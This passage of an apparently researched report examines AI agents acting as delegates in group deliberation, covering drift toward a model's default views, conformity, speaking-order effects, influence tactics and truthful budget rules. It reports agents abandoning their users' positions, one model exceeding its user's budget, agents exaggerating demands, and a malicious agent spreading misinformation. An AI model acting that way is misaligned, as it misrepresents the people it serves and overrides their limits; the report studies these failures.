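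The gains did not extend to behaviour, perhaps because people do not always act on the values they express. Participants also played economic games with real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. Predictions from surveys and two-hour interviews were off by 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, no better than predicting the average choice for everyone (0.28).

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, got much weaker results. Each of their "digital twins" was a copy of GPT-4.1 given one person's answers to over 500 questions. Across 19 new studies, with outcomes such as whether someone would share a news article, the twins' answers were off by about a quarter of the scale on average. Twins given only demographic facts were equally accurate. The full twins were somewhat better at telling people apart, but their average correlation with people's real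 answers was only 0.20, and lower on political questions.

A correlation can improve without the predictions getting closer to people's actual answers. Suppose two people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. An agent that knows only their demographics might answer 3 for both, missing each by one point. A fuller profile might lead to answers of 3 and 5, which puts the two people in the right order but still misses each by one point.

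The two studies used different models and different measures, so their numbers are hard to compare. Changing the model doesn't seem to be enough, since Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro and found performance modest at best. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) similarly reports, on another benchmark, that giving an ordinary chat model a persona did not improve its predictions about individuals.

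A likelier explanation is that the studies differed in how close their questions were to what the model had been told. Park and colleagues removed questions that duplicated the interview, but the interviews still contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it in about four in ten. Peng and colleagues asked about things that a personality test or a pricing study may reveal little about. If this explanation is right, a delegate will be fairly reliable on subjects its user has talked about and much less reliable on others. The interview need not be very long. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

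### Keeping to a view under argument

In early experiments, agents quickly lost their assigned views. Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, had Republican and Democratic agents debate gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. They told a third agent only that it was an American, so its answers showed the model's default position. During the debates, the partisan agents moved towards this default.

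The same drift appeared without the third agent, so persuasion by that agent was not the reason. Two Republican agents also became more moderate when they talked to each other, whereas like-minded people often become more extreme. The researchers then trained the model Mistral 7B on 2,000 answers written from one party's viewpoint. The agents' personas stayed the same, but their views now drifted towards that party's viewpoint.

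When a group combines its views, a drift like this doesn't cancel out, because every agent shares it.

Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024), in *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*, gave groups of five GPT-3.5 agents different nationalities and had them discuss international relations. They kept only agents whose initial answers fit survey results from their assigned country. In debates, 3.12% of messages came from an agent claiming the wrong nationality. Afterwards, 15.59% of the agents' private opinions matched neither their own earlier answer nor anything anyone had said. Instructions to stand firm did not help. When the agents were asked to collaborate instead of debate, the rates were 0.26% and 8.85%.

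Both experiments used models that are now old, but newer ones have related problems. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) had five agents with different starting positions talk for 20 rounds, and fitted a standard model of social influence to their opinions. The agents' average susceptibility to the group was over 80% for every language model tested, including DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o mini. At 80%, an agent that starts at 9 on a ten-point scale in a group averaging 5 would move to 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 9 = 5.8.

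Some agents never adopt their assigned view. In *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), agents with opposed personas drafted constitutions. One persona, the Hegemon, was supposed to be an adversary, but with two of the models, its proposals were indistinguishable from cooperative ones before the debate began. Anyone who read only the final text could have wrongly concluded that the debate had persuaded the Hegemon.

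An agent can also give in while retaining traces of its original reasoning. *Silent Dissent* (Ni, 2026) examined the internal activity of four small open models after a unanimous majority had led them to change their answers to factual questions. Traces of the premise behind the original answer often remained, most clearly in Qwen3.5-4B. They persisted even when Ni hid the model's earlier answer, so the model was probably deriving the premise again from the question, not just recalling what it had said. It is unclear whether the same happens with values. Even if it does, these traces don't help the person the agent represents, because the other agents and whoever writes the final decision see only what the agent says.

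### Does a briefing from a living person help?

A delegate agent has an important advantage over all these personas because it doesn't have to guess its user's opinion from their age and region. If each delegate reports what its user said, the group starts with the right spread of views, at least among the people who took part.

In one version of the Shin-Kori replay, the researchers told each agent which side its real respondent had chosen in the first survey. Depending on the model, 30% to 49% of these agents had themselves picked a different side after reading the summaries. Of those, 88% to 100% still ended the discussion on their respondent's side, so one line of briefing was usually enough to override the model's own leaning.

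Final support for resuming construction rose to between 51% and 54% in five of the six models, closer to the panel's 59.2%. Much of the remaining gap probably came from the agents for undecided respondents, which were not given a side. If every GPT-6-sol agent that was given a side kept to it, only about 41% of the others favoured resuming. The model seems to have used its own view when the briefing did not supply one.

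But holding a position for three rounds is different from representing someone in a discussion. *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether agents can represent people in this way. The researchers recorded 2,788 people in the United States discussing controversial statements in groups of four. Each person privately rated their agreement from 1 to 6 and gave reasons, talked with each of the other three in turn, and then gave a new private rating. The researchers then gave agents the same people's ratings, reasons and first public posts, and had the agents continue the discussion.

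People's views moved slightly closer together. The standard deviation of the private ratings in a group fell by 0.10 among people and by 0.34 among agents running on Llama-3.1-8B. One participant, who thought the mainstream news was biased and owned by billionaires, kept a rating of 1 on whether news organisations do a good job. The agent given that person's opinion and reasons announced a "change of heart" and ended at 6.

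Training the model on other groups' real discussions reduced the fall to 0.06, and the agent for the news sceptic then stayed at 1. So excessive agreement isn't inevitable, although Llama-3.1-8B is a small, old model, and even after training, individual agents still changed their minds differently from people.

These results suggest that an agent briefed on a person's views avoids the worst failures of simulated publics, but only on the points the briefing covers and only if it is repeatedly reminded of those points. Participants in the Google DeepMind experiment generally felt that their agents had represented them accurately, but Anthis and colleagues did not compare the agents' positions with what the same people would have said in the discussion.

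### A test for delegates

A direct test would need real people, their delegates and the same arguments for both:

1. Each person briefs a delegate and then privately answers further questions on the topic, including some that the briefing did not cover. The delegate answers them too, before any discussion. This would catch agents that, like the Hegemon, fail from the start.
2. Two other agents answer the same questions, one with only the person's demographic facts and one with no information about them. The delegate has to do better than both.
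3. The person and the delegate separately face the same counterarguments, and each then gives a final position.
4. Another group of people answers twice with no arguments in between, to show how much answers change by chance.

The sample should include many people who disagree with the model's default position, because an agent that drifts towards that position will still appear to accurately represent anyone who already shares it.

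The outcome test that Jarrett and colleagues propose is worth adding, but it can't replace these comparisons, because one agent's mistakes may not change the decision of a group of five.

The delegate should also have to beat an agent that only repeats the briefing. Suppose A wanted to divide the 100 points as (70, 10, 10, 10) but, after hearing the arguments, would prefer (60, 20, 10, 10). A delegate that drifts to the group average of (30, 30, 20, 20) has a similarity score of 70 with A's new view. One that ignores the discussion and repeats the original budget scores 90. People in the experiment by Chuang and colleagues also converged only slightly, so repetition may be hard to beat. If delegates can't beat it, averaging the original briefings would represent people at least as well without any discussion.

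## Does discussion shift a group's moral verdict?

Deliberation is supposed to change minds, so a shift in a group's verdict is not a fault in itself, but its cause matters. The verdict can shift because discussion pushes every agent the same way, or because of something unrelated to anyone's values, such as who speaks first.

### A thousand everyday dilemmas

In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) used posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a personal conflict and ask who was to blame. From 3,272 posts written in early 2025, they kept the 1,000 on which commenters disagreed most. Models had to choose one of five verdicts: the poster is at fault, the poster is not, everyone is, nobody is, or the post leaves out too much to tell.

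The models debated in two formats. In the simultaneous format, which was ordinary multi-agent debate, two models answered separately in each round until they agreed or had completed four rounds. In the sequential format, they took turns, so the second model read the first one's verdict before giving its own. Their instructions were to find the correct verdict and not to change sides just to agree.

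In the simultaneous format, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in only 3.1% of dilemmas when it debated Claude 3.7 Sonnet and in 0.6% (six dilemmas) when it debated Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude and Gemini changed theirs in 28% to 41% of dilemmas, depending on the partner.

As a result, the pair's verdict was usually the one GPT-4.1 had started with. GPT-4.1 and Gemini disagreed at first on 464 dilemmas and later agreed on 290 of them. Since GPT-4.1 changed its verdict only six times, at least 284 of those agreements (98%) must have been on its original verdict. The same calculation gives at least 87% for its debates with Claude.

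The models also started with different leanings. GPT-4.1 cleared the author of blame in 79% to 85% of its first answers, Claude in about 55% and Gemini in about 51%. Discussion made the pairs more lenient towards authors, mainly because GPT-4.1, the most lenient model, was also the least likely to change its verdict.

### Who speaks first

GPT-4.1 no longer stuck to its own verdict when it spoke second. It and Claude agreed within one round on nearly 90% of dilemmas when Claude went first, but on only 40% when GPT-4.1 did. They agreed on 66% without seeing each other's answers, so seeing GPT-4.1's verdict may even have made Claude more likely to disagree. Gemini behaved like GPT-4.1, and about 90% of its debates ended in one round when it went second.

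Speaking order also mattered with all three models. When GPT-4.1 went first and Claude last, the group cleared the author in over 70% of dilemmas. This effect disappeared when Claude went second.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen separated these tendencies with a statistical model. It predicts each verdict from the agent's usual preferences, the dilemma, inertia, and conformity. Inertia is the pull of the agent's own previous verdict, and conformity is the pull of verdicts that other agents have already given, in earlier rounds or the current one.

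| | Its own previous verdict | A peer's verdict in an earlier round | A peer's verdict in the same round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 1.30 | 9.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.47 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 0.99 | 5.21 |

Each number multiplies the odds of a verdict, so 1 means no effect. Suppose GPT-4.1 would otherwise choose a verdict 20% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 4. If a peer has just given that verdict in the same round, the odds rise to 9.2 to 4, a probability of about 70%. For Claude, the probability would barely change.

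The table helps explain why GPT-4.1 is the model least likely to change its verdict in the simultaneous format but the most likely to conform in the sequential one. In the simultaneous format, it has already given a verdict when it reads a peer's, whereas when it speaks second in the sequential format, it has not yet given one.

The models' reasons converged along with their verdicts. Another model labelled each explanation with up to five values, such as personal autonomy or empathy. When a pair moved from disagreement to agreement, the overlap between their values grew by 30% to 60%, compared with 6% to 17% when they never agreed. Claude and Gemini often adopted GPT-4.1's emphasis on autonomy and personal boundaries. Persuasion could explain this, but a model that switches for another reason also has to justify its new verdict, and can easily borrow its partner's reasons. The order effects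 suggest that persuasion is not the whole explanation, since coming first doesn't make an argument better.

Some of the change happened before any discussion. Gemini found the author not at fault in about 27% of dilemmas when it judged them alone, and in about 51% when it had instructions for a debate but had not yet read anything from its partner.

These models are old and do not reason at length before answering, and Sachdeva and van Nuenen warn that newer ones may behave differently. The pattern varied even among the older models. DeepSeek-V3.2 had about as much inertia as GPT-4.1, but a peer's verdict in the same round roughly halved its odds of choosing that verdict. So a designer can't correct for order effects without testing the models in use.

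### Copies of one model accept more harm

In the Reddit debates, one model's leaning prevailed over another's. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) found a shift even in groups made up of copies of the same model, where this could not happen. They tested GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, QwQ, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 on standard dilemmas from moral psychology, such as whether to push one person to their death to save five.

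A model working alone rated how acceptable the action was, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). A higher rating means a more utilitarian judgment, in which the greatest total benefit matters more than rules against harming people. In the group condition, two or three copies of the model discussed the case for six rounds, with instructions to seek a consensus, and then each rated the action privately.

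When the dilemma involved harming someone directly, groups gave higher ratings than single models. Discussion multiplied the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale by about 1.8. For example, if a single model gave 30% of such actions a 5 or more, a group would do so for about 44%. All six models shifted in this direction, by factors ranging from 1.8 for GPT-4.1, which shifted only in groups of three, to 5.2 for Gemma 3. Discussion did not significantly change ratings of indirect harm, such as flipping a switch that kills one person and saves several. Results on a further set of dilemmas were mixed, and Qwen2.5 groups became less willing to endorse harmful actions.

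In one published discussion, a parent in wartime must choose which of their two children an enemy doctor will kill. If the parent refuses to choose, the doctor will kill both. Two agents initially rate the acceptability of making the choice at 2 and 3, and both end the discussion at 6. One then goes up to 7 in private. Their early messages make a real argument, that the parent is acting under extreme duress. After that they mostly repeat themselves, and one agent raises its rating because the scores "might still underestimate the complexity" of the case, though complexity is no reason to find an act more acceptable rather than less.

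Human groups shift in the same direction. Keshmirian and colleagues cite three studies in which people who decided together accepted more harm for a greater benefit than people who decided alone. One of these studies found that groups were more sensitive to consequences but no less attached to moral rules.

The cause of the shift in language models is unsettled. The researchers propose that some models become less attached to rules in groups and that others become more impartial, giving strangers' welfare the same weight as that of family. They report that impartiality rose when they pooled all the models, but their results for individual models show that it fell in five of the six. Willingness to cause direct harm rose in five of the six, which fits the first explanation better.

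It's also unclear how much of the shift came from interacting with other models. The lone models rated each case once, whereas the groups wrote about it for six rounds. The experiment didn't test a single model reconsidering a case six times by itself. The sealed monologues that Jang and colleagues ran on policy questions suggest that repeated reconsideration could account for a good part of the shift.

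### Facts drop out as positions converge

Wan and colleagues did include that kind of control when they tracked which facts agents kept mentioning. On questions about the news, GPT-4.1 agents lost 19% of the most important facts when they rewrote their own answers for three rounds without seeing other agents' answers, and 68% in a full discussion. Most of the loss in the discussion therefore came from reading and responding to other agents.

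In one of the moral disputes the agents discuss, a couple have paid for a holiday abroad, but the boyfriend's passport expired long ago. The author is tired of reminding him and plans to say nothing more and travel alone if necessary. One agent starts out thinking the author is wrong. By the third round it has moved most of the way towards the majority, which sides with the author. Its last message no longer mentions how long the passport has been out of date, that the couple have argued about it, or that the author intends to go alone.

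Some of this loss would occur in any summary, and Wan and colleagues acknowledge that some compression is useful. But the lost facts were more specific than the ones that remained. In 64.5% of the moral disputes, GPT-5 judged that the facts remaining after three rounds would seriously mislead a reader about what had happened.

The agents began with assigned positions on both sides, and their positions converged. In 59% to 76% of cases, the final majority matched the answer the same model gives when asked directly. A coin toss would match half the time, so the model's own opinion seems to have a moderate influence on the outcome.

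The researchers also tested moral disputes on which almost everyone agrees, keeping only those where the model alone gave the accepted answer. After discussion, the group's verdict was wrong in about 19% of these cases. This figure probably overstates the harm from discussion, because a second attempt at these cases could not improve on the first and each agent saw only some of the facts.

Telling agents to be stubborn preserved disagreement but did little to stop them from dropping facts. A team of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 still mentioned 60% of the critical news facts after three rounds. This is close to the three models' average in single-model groups, so mixing models seems to have added little.

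### Biases that no single agent shows

A group can also favour an option that none of its members preferred at the start. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) reported this for agents playing a naming game. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied how the effect depends on group size in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*.

In each turn of one game, two agents drawn at random each pick one of two words. They gain 100 points if they match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent has a record of only its last five encounters and no information about the rest of the population. Even so, the whole population usually settles on one word.

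The researchers tested eleven word pairs on GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, comparing the words agents chose before the game with the words populations settled on. Groups sometimes amplified a preference their members already had, sometimes developed one when members had none, and sometimes reversed the members' preference. Llama agents, for instance, initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more favoured "gay".

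Individually unbiased agents can produce a biased group. In a simplified example, an agent with no history picks word A or word B with equal probability. After meeting a partner who said A, it says A 90% of the time, but after meeting one who said B, it says B only 80% of the time. If half the population says A now, the share will be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 55% in the next round and 58.5% in the one after, and it will keep rising towards two thirds. Testing each agent before the game would not reveal this bias, because it appears only when agents respond to one another.

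Random variation can obscure such an asymmetry in a small group, but the variation averages out in a large one. GPT-4o agents started with no preference between "White" and "African", yet groups of 3 settled on "African" in 60% of runs, groups of 10 in 72%, groups of 100 in 98% and groups of 1,000 in every run.

Flint and colleagues point out that this is a disagreement between a group and its members, not a departure from human values. Matching words for points is also very different from weighing reasons, and most of the results come from simulations based on the models' word probabilities. The finding still matters for systems like Habermolt that may grow to thousands of agents, because a pilot with five delegates could look unbiased even if the full system is biased.

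### Do varied values make a group more stable?

Some researchers hope that giving agents different values will protect a group against these effects. In *On the Dynamics of Multi-Agent LLM Communities Driven by Value Diversity*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built communities of 4, 10 or 30 agents running on Llama-3.1-70B. Some communities shared one outlook, such as a concern for security and tradition. Others had a balanced mix of values, and a control group had no assigned values. The agents chatted freely for 25 rounds, and then each proposed two rules for the community.

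Huang and colleagues conclude that diversity makes values more stable, but that extreme differences cause instability. They surveyed the agents' values every five rounds but report no figures from those surveys, which could have tested this conclusion. They also say that their overall score for group performance rose steadily with diversity, with no downturn at the extreme.

In the control group, nearly 90% of the rules were what the researchers call Rousseauian, meaning cooperative and consensus-seeking. Among agents with assigned values, that share was 80.3%, and another 15.7% of rules dealt with individual rights and fair procedure. Agents with assigned values therefore wrote somewhat more varied rules, but each agent wrote its own, so the variety may simply reflect the personas.

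A stable community might not be representative. In the simulations in *Human Values Matter* (2026), communities became more stable when every agent put more weight on benevolence and less stable when every agent put more weight on tradition. A designer aiming for stability would therefore have a reason to leave out agents that represent people who value tradition.

### When a shift is a fault

A group that reaches a different verdict from the ones its members started with may have learned something, as C would from hearing that existing law covers the third priority. A utilitarian could argue that the groups in the experiment by Keshmirian and colleagues judged better than their members did alone, because they overcame a squeamishness about doing direct harm to save lives. Human groups shift in the same direction, so it's hard to dismiss the shift as a malfunction.

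No participant would cite speaking order, or the number of identical agents in the discussion, as a reason for a verdict. If changing either one changes the verdict, the verdict depends at least partly on something other than the participants' values. Developers can easily test for the effect of speaking order by repeating the same discussion several times with the order shuffled and counting how often the verdict changes.

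Changing verdicts too rarely can also be a fault. GPT-4.1's verdicts hardly changed in simultaneous debates, but a model that keeps its opening view in 99% of dilemmas is probably not taking into account the arguments it reads. A delegate should stay true to its user's values without sticking to a verdict just because it gave it first.

Shuffling would not reveal the utilitarian shift, which appeared in all six models. Suppose the agents representing the nurse, the lawyer and the patients' advocate come to accept taking a ventilator from one patient to save two others, although all three people oppose it. If the agents found a consideration that the three people had missed, the agents should tell them about it. If the three still object after hearing it, the agents no longer represent them, even if some philosophers would agree with the agents.

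The risk may be greater for some values than for others. *ValueFlow* (2026) measured how far peers could shift Qwen3-8B's expressed values. Widely shared values such as true friendship and self-discipline were fairly resistant, while values that depend more on context, such as preserving one's public image, shifted much more. Discussion could therefore change how an agent weighs considerations on which people differ, even if its commitment to friendship stays intact.

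Separating the exchange of information from the decision can limit these effects. Wu and Ito argue in *The Hidden Strength of Disagreement* that agents which share information but decide independently keep some of their diversity and can adapt better when circumstances change. Delegates would pool facts and arguments in a shared list, then each would judge separately what its user would now want, and a published rule would combine those judgments. The order of the list could still sway agents, but no agent would see another's verdict before giving its own.

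## Who gains influence, and can the process be gamed?

Speaking order is one of several things that can give a participant influence without a better argument. People could also tell their delegates to write longer messages, refuse to compromise or ask for more than they want, and some could pay for a better model. One person's gain then usually comes at other people's expense. Suppose A's agent moves the group's budget from the average, (30, 30, 20, 20), to (45, 20, 17.5, 17.5). A's score rises from 60 to 75, while B's falls to 50 and C's to 55. The total is still 180, so anyone who checks only total satisfaction will miss the change.

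### Six factors in 5,947 discussions

Anthis and colleagues measured these advantages in budget discussions among five agents, each representing a simulated persona. They started 6,000 discussions and lost 53 because models refused to discuss biological research. They randomly varied six features at once, which let them estimate the effect of each one separately:

- **Message length.** Each persona told its agent to write about 5 to 100 words per message.
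- **Cooperativeness.** This ran from 1, for an agent that pushes its persona's views without compromising, to 10, for a warm and flexible one.
- **Analytical style.** This ran from 1, for simple appeals to emotion and identity, to 10, for step-by-step arguments with evidence.
- **Numbers.** The persona gave its agent no percentages to argue for, its true percentages, or an instruction to exaggerate them.
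- **Speaking order.** Each agent had a fixed place in every round.
- **Model.** The five agents in a discussion each ran on a different model: Mistral Large, Kimi K3, GLM-5.2, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.

An agent's influence was measured as the similarity between the budget its persona wanted beforehand and the group's final budget. Agents gained influence by writing longer messages, cooperating less, making numerical demands and taking later turns. Claude agents had more influence than each of the other four models and Mistral agents had less, while the remaining three did not differ significantly.

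Analytical style was the only feature with no significant effect. This is some evidence against the idea that better reasoning wins, although an agent instructed to sound analytical doesn't necessarily reason better.

The effect sizes below come from a second experiment with 6,000 discussions among agents that all ran on Gemini models. The same five features mattered there. For the three features on a sliding scale, the table shows the average effect of one step multiplied by the full range.

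| Change | Gain in similarity score |
|---|---|
| Having an agent in the group, compared with a group where the persona had none | 6.2 |
| Messages of 100 words instead of 5 | 3.4 |
| Cooperativeness of 1 instead of 10 | 3.1 |
| True percentages instead of no numbers | 2.5 |
| Exaggerated percentages instead of no numbers | 2.1 |
| Speaking fifth instead of first | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro instead of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.3 |
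| Analytical style of 10 instead of 1 | −0.1 (not significant) |

Each advantage is small. A gain of 3.4 points would raise A's score from 60 to 63.4 by moving 3.4% of the money to A's favourite priority. But in a budget the size of Madrid's €30 million, that is about €1 million. If the advantages add up, an agent that writes long, stubborn, numerical messages and speaks last would score almost 11 points higher than its opposite, which is more than the 6.2 points an average persona gained from having an agent.

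Some of this influence could be legitimate. Anthis and colleagues note that a person with more detailed or firmer views might reasonably want an agent that writes more and concedes less. In the experiment, though, personas got such agents by chance, so the extra influence did not reflect stronger views.

The result on exaggeration is more reassuring. The agent was instructed to wait for the group's first draft and then overshoot. For example, if the persona wanted 60% for a priority and the draft gave it 40%, the agent was to demand 100%. This worked no better than arguing for the true numbers, and in the main experiment it worked significantly worse. But the experiments tested only one way of exaggerating, and a subtler one might do better.

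Naming a figure may help because it gives the group something to start from. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that agents can work out what the other side values but rarely use this to bargain well, and that their final agreements depend heavily on the opening offers.

The advantage of speaking late is less general. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), the first speaker influenced all three agents' early statements, which leaned further right when a Republican agent opened and further left when a Democrat did. The difference had mostly disappeared by the closing remarks. In *CalBench* (2026), where agents schedule meetings, first and later speakers got equally good schedules. *When Order Matters* (2026) cites an experiment in which the viewpoints that agents read last had the most influence.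 That fits the Google DeepMind process, where the fifth agent's message is the last one before the Policy Writer's next draft.

### Lying to a formula

Exaggerating did not work better than honesty with the Policy Writer, but it does with a plain average. If A claims to want (100, 0, 0, 0), the average becomes (40, 26.7, 16.7, 16.7). A's score, measured against what A really wants, rises from 60 to 70, while B's falls to 56.7 and C's to 53.3.

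Exaggeration doesn't cancel out when everyone does it. If B claims (0, 100, 0, 0) and C claims (0, 0, 50, 50), A and B score 63.3 each and C scores 53.3. C loses because C's honest budget was already close to the most extreme one C could submit.

A's lie has no effect on the rescaled median, because the middle request for every priority is still 10. But other lies can succeed. Suppose three people are dividing 100 points among three priorities and want (40, 20, 40), (0, 50, 50) and (60, 40, 0). All three medians are 40, so after rescaling each priority gets a third of the points, and the first person scores 86.7. If that person claims to want (50, 0, 50) instead, the medians become 50, 40 and 50, which rescale to (35.7, 28.6, 35.7). The person's score, judged by what they really want, rises to 91.4.

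The best-known result about voters misreporting their preferences is the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s. It concerns rules that pick one winner from people's rankings when at least three options can win. Unless such a rule always picks the same person's favourite, a voter can sometimes get a better result by submitting a false ranking.

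In the election with 23 voters, Z won under the Borda count with 25 points to Y's 24. Nine voters ranked Y first, Z second and X last. If two of them had ranked Z last instead, Z would have dropped to 23 points and their favourite, Y, would have won.

The theorem does not cover choices between two options, where majority rule gives nobody a reason to lie, or rules that use chance. It also assumes that people might rank the options in any order. If everyone judges the options along one scale and prefers those closer to their own position, nobody gains by lying when the group chooses the median position. Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that a lie sometimes helps. To find such a lie, a voter usually has to know roughly how the others will vote, which is hard in a secret ballot but may be easier for agents that have just read one another's messages.

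### Budget rules that reward honesty

Budgets can escape the theorem if people judge them by distance from their ideal, as the similarity score does. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2019), in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*, used this to design a family of truthful rules, meaning that no one can raise their own score by misreporting. One of them, called independent markets, would divide the money among A, B and C as follows:

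1. Add four imaginary voters, one more than the number of people. These "phantoms" start by requesting nothing for any priority.
2. Raise the phantoms' requests steadily, keeping them evenly spaced at 0, t, 2t and 3t.
3. For each priority, take the median of the seven requests, three from people and four from phantoms.
4. Stop when the medians add up to 100.

This happens when t is 25. The requests for the first priority are then 0, 10, 10, 25, 50, 70 and 75, with a median of 25. The other medians are also 25, so the group's budget is (25, 25, 25, 25). Here the budget matches the rescaled median, and A's claim of (100, 0, 0, 0) again changes nothing.

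The proof that A cannot gain by lying has two steps. First, suppose A lies while the phantoms stay where they are. A's report can move a median only by crossing to the other side of it, and this always pushes the median away from what A wants. Second, the medians may no longer add up to 100, so the phantoms have to move to correct the total. This correction may help A, but never by more than the first step hurt A.

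Truthful rules can still treat minorities very differently. Take again the group of five in which two more people share A's view.

| Rule | Group budget | Score of A's group | B's score | C's score | Truthful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | (46, 22, 16, 16) | 76 | 52 | 52 | No |
| Independent markets | (50, 16.7, 16.7, 16.7) | 80 | 46.7 | 53.3 | Yes |
| Highest total score | (70, 10, 10, 10) | 100 | 40 | 40 | Yes |

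The last rule picks the budget with the highest total score and breaks ties in favour of the most even one. It gives a majority of three everything it asked for. In a starker example from Freeman and colleagues, 100 people want all the money for one project and 99 want it all for another. The last rule gives the second project nothing, while the independent markets rule splits the money almost equally.

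However, independent markets sometimes picks a budget when another would be better for some people and worse for no one. Freeman and colleagues prove that only the highest-total rule in their family always avoids this, so a group choosing from that family has to choose between this efficiency and proportional shares. In *Truthful Budget Aggregation*, De Berg, Freeman and colleagues (2024) found new truthful rules outside the family, but proved that the same limits on fairness apply to every truthful rule that changes smoothly with the requests and treats all people and all priorities alike.

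The guarantee also depends on the similarity score being the right measure, so someone who cared about only one priority could still have a reason to lie.

### Does the guarantee survive a discussion?

The proof assumes that everyone else's requests are fixed, but the purpose of a discussion is to change them. Suppose A, B and C agree to use independent markets, and their agents talk first. A's agent persuades B's agent to request (40, 40, 10, 10) instead of (10, 70, 10, 10). The rule then gives (40, 20, 20, 20). If we measure each score against the person's original budget, A's rises from 55 to 70, while B's falls to 50 and C's falls from 70 to 60.

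Nobody misreported their request to the formula. If A's agent had a good argument that B would accept, deliberation did its job, and the score against B's old budget no longer means much. But the result is the same if B's agent gave in to a long, insistent message or believed something false. A truthful rule prevents anyone from gaining by misreporting in the final step, once the others' requests are fixed, but it doesn't protect against what agents say to one another before then.

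The Google DeepMind process lacks even the narrower guarantee, because the Policy Writer has no fixed formula. Exaggeration failed in the experiment, but that result covers one model's response to one tactic, and a different model or tactic could give a different result.

### Stronger and weaker models

In price bargaining, the quality of a person's agent can make a large difference. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had agents haggle over cars, electronics and houses. When DeepSeek-R1 played both sides, the buyer's discount averaged 6.1%. When DeepSeek-R1 bought from three weaker models, those sellers took in 9.5% less on average than DeepSeek-R1 had as a seller. Weaker buyers paid 1% to 2% more. One of the weaker models, Qwen2.5-7B, exceeded its user's budget in 11.8% of cases.

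Newer models show a similar gap. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded belongings on behalf of 69 employees, who each had $100 to spend. The company ran four versions of the market at once, and in two of them each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus sold the same item for $3.64 more on average than Haiku did, and the median price was $12. Opus got $65 for a broken folding bike that Haiku sold to the same buyer for $38.

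People did not seem to notice when their agent was losing. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. This is a serious problem for delegation, because people who can't tell won't complain or switch agents.

A more capable model does not always win, however. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models over supply contracts. Among OpenAI's models, the stronger buyer did slightly better against a GPT-5.2 seller, with GPT-5.2 capturing 37.9% of the gain and GPT-5-mini 35.2%. But Alibaba's best Qwen model, though highly capable, kept only 27% as a seller against other companies' best models, while Google's kept 48%. Capability more reliably helped models avoid losses. The weakest models accepted loss-making contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, and the strongest never did.

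An agent's instructions can matter more than its model. In the same experiment, the level of patience stated in the agents' prompts accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how they split the gain. In Anthropic's market, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect. This may differ from the Google DeepMind result partly because 69 people are too few to detect an advantage of two or three percent. A buyer or seller can also refuse a pushy offer and deal with someone else, whereas a Policy Writer has to take account of every agent in the group.

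### What might even things out

The simplest remedy is to take some of these choices away from users. An organiser could give all agents the same length limit and level of cooperativeness, and collect percentages from everyone in the same form. The Google DeepMind interviewer may not ask for exact percentages, so only people who volunteer them get the benefit.

Anthis and colleagues suggest speaking budgets, under which an agent could speak up to, say, ten times, whenever it chose. Nobody has tested how this would affect influence. A budget would let an agent save its turns for what its user cares about most, but a skilled agent might also save them for the end, when they seem to count for more.

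A random speaking order gives every agent the same chance of a good position, but one agent still speaks first in any single discussion. A fairer method would be to run five discussions, rotate the order so that each agent speaks once in every position, and average the final budgets. This takes five times as much computation, which may be acceptable for an important decision.

Unequal models are harder to deal with. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) calls delegation to AI agents a new source of inequality and warns that patterns of use will be hard to change once established. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) lists two proposed remedies: a baseline service for everyone, and credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar ability. Credentials might work in a market, but they make little sense when one decision binds everybody, because people with weak and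 strong agents have to share the same budget.

A common model for all delegates would suit that case better, but every agent would then share the same leanings, and the model may represent some people less accurately than others. In the Gemini experiment, the choice of model mattered less than message length, cooperativeness or numbers, so a common model alone would leave most of the measured advantages in place.

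Using a fixed rule for the final step seems the most valuable change. If independent markets replaced the Policy Writer, long messages and late turns could no longer directly affect the final numbers. They could still sway the other agents, so people should confirm their own requests before the rule combines them. To save time, the system could contact only people whose agent is about to depart from their original budget by more than a few points. B would then learn that their agent was about to give up 30 points, and could refuse.

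All of this assumes that the participants are real and that their agents tell the truth. Wan and colleagues found that a single malicious agent can introduce misinformation into a discussion, which is easier when the other agents have stopped mentioning many of the facts. A shared list of checked facts would help prevent this.

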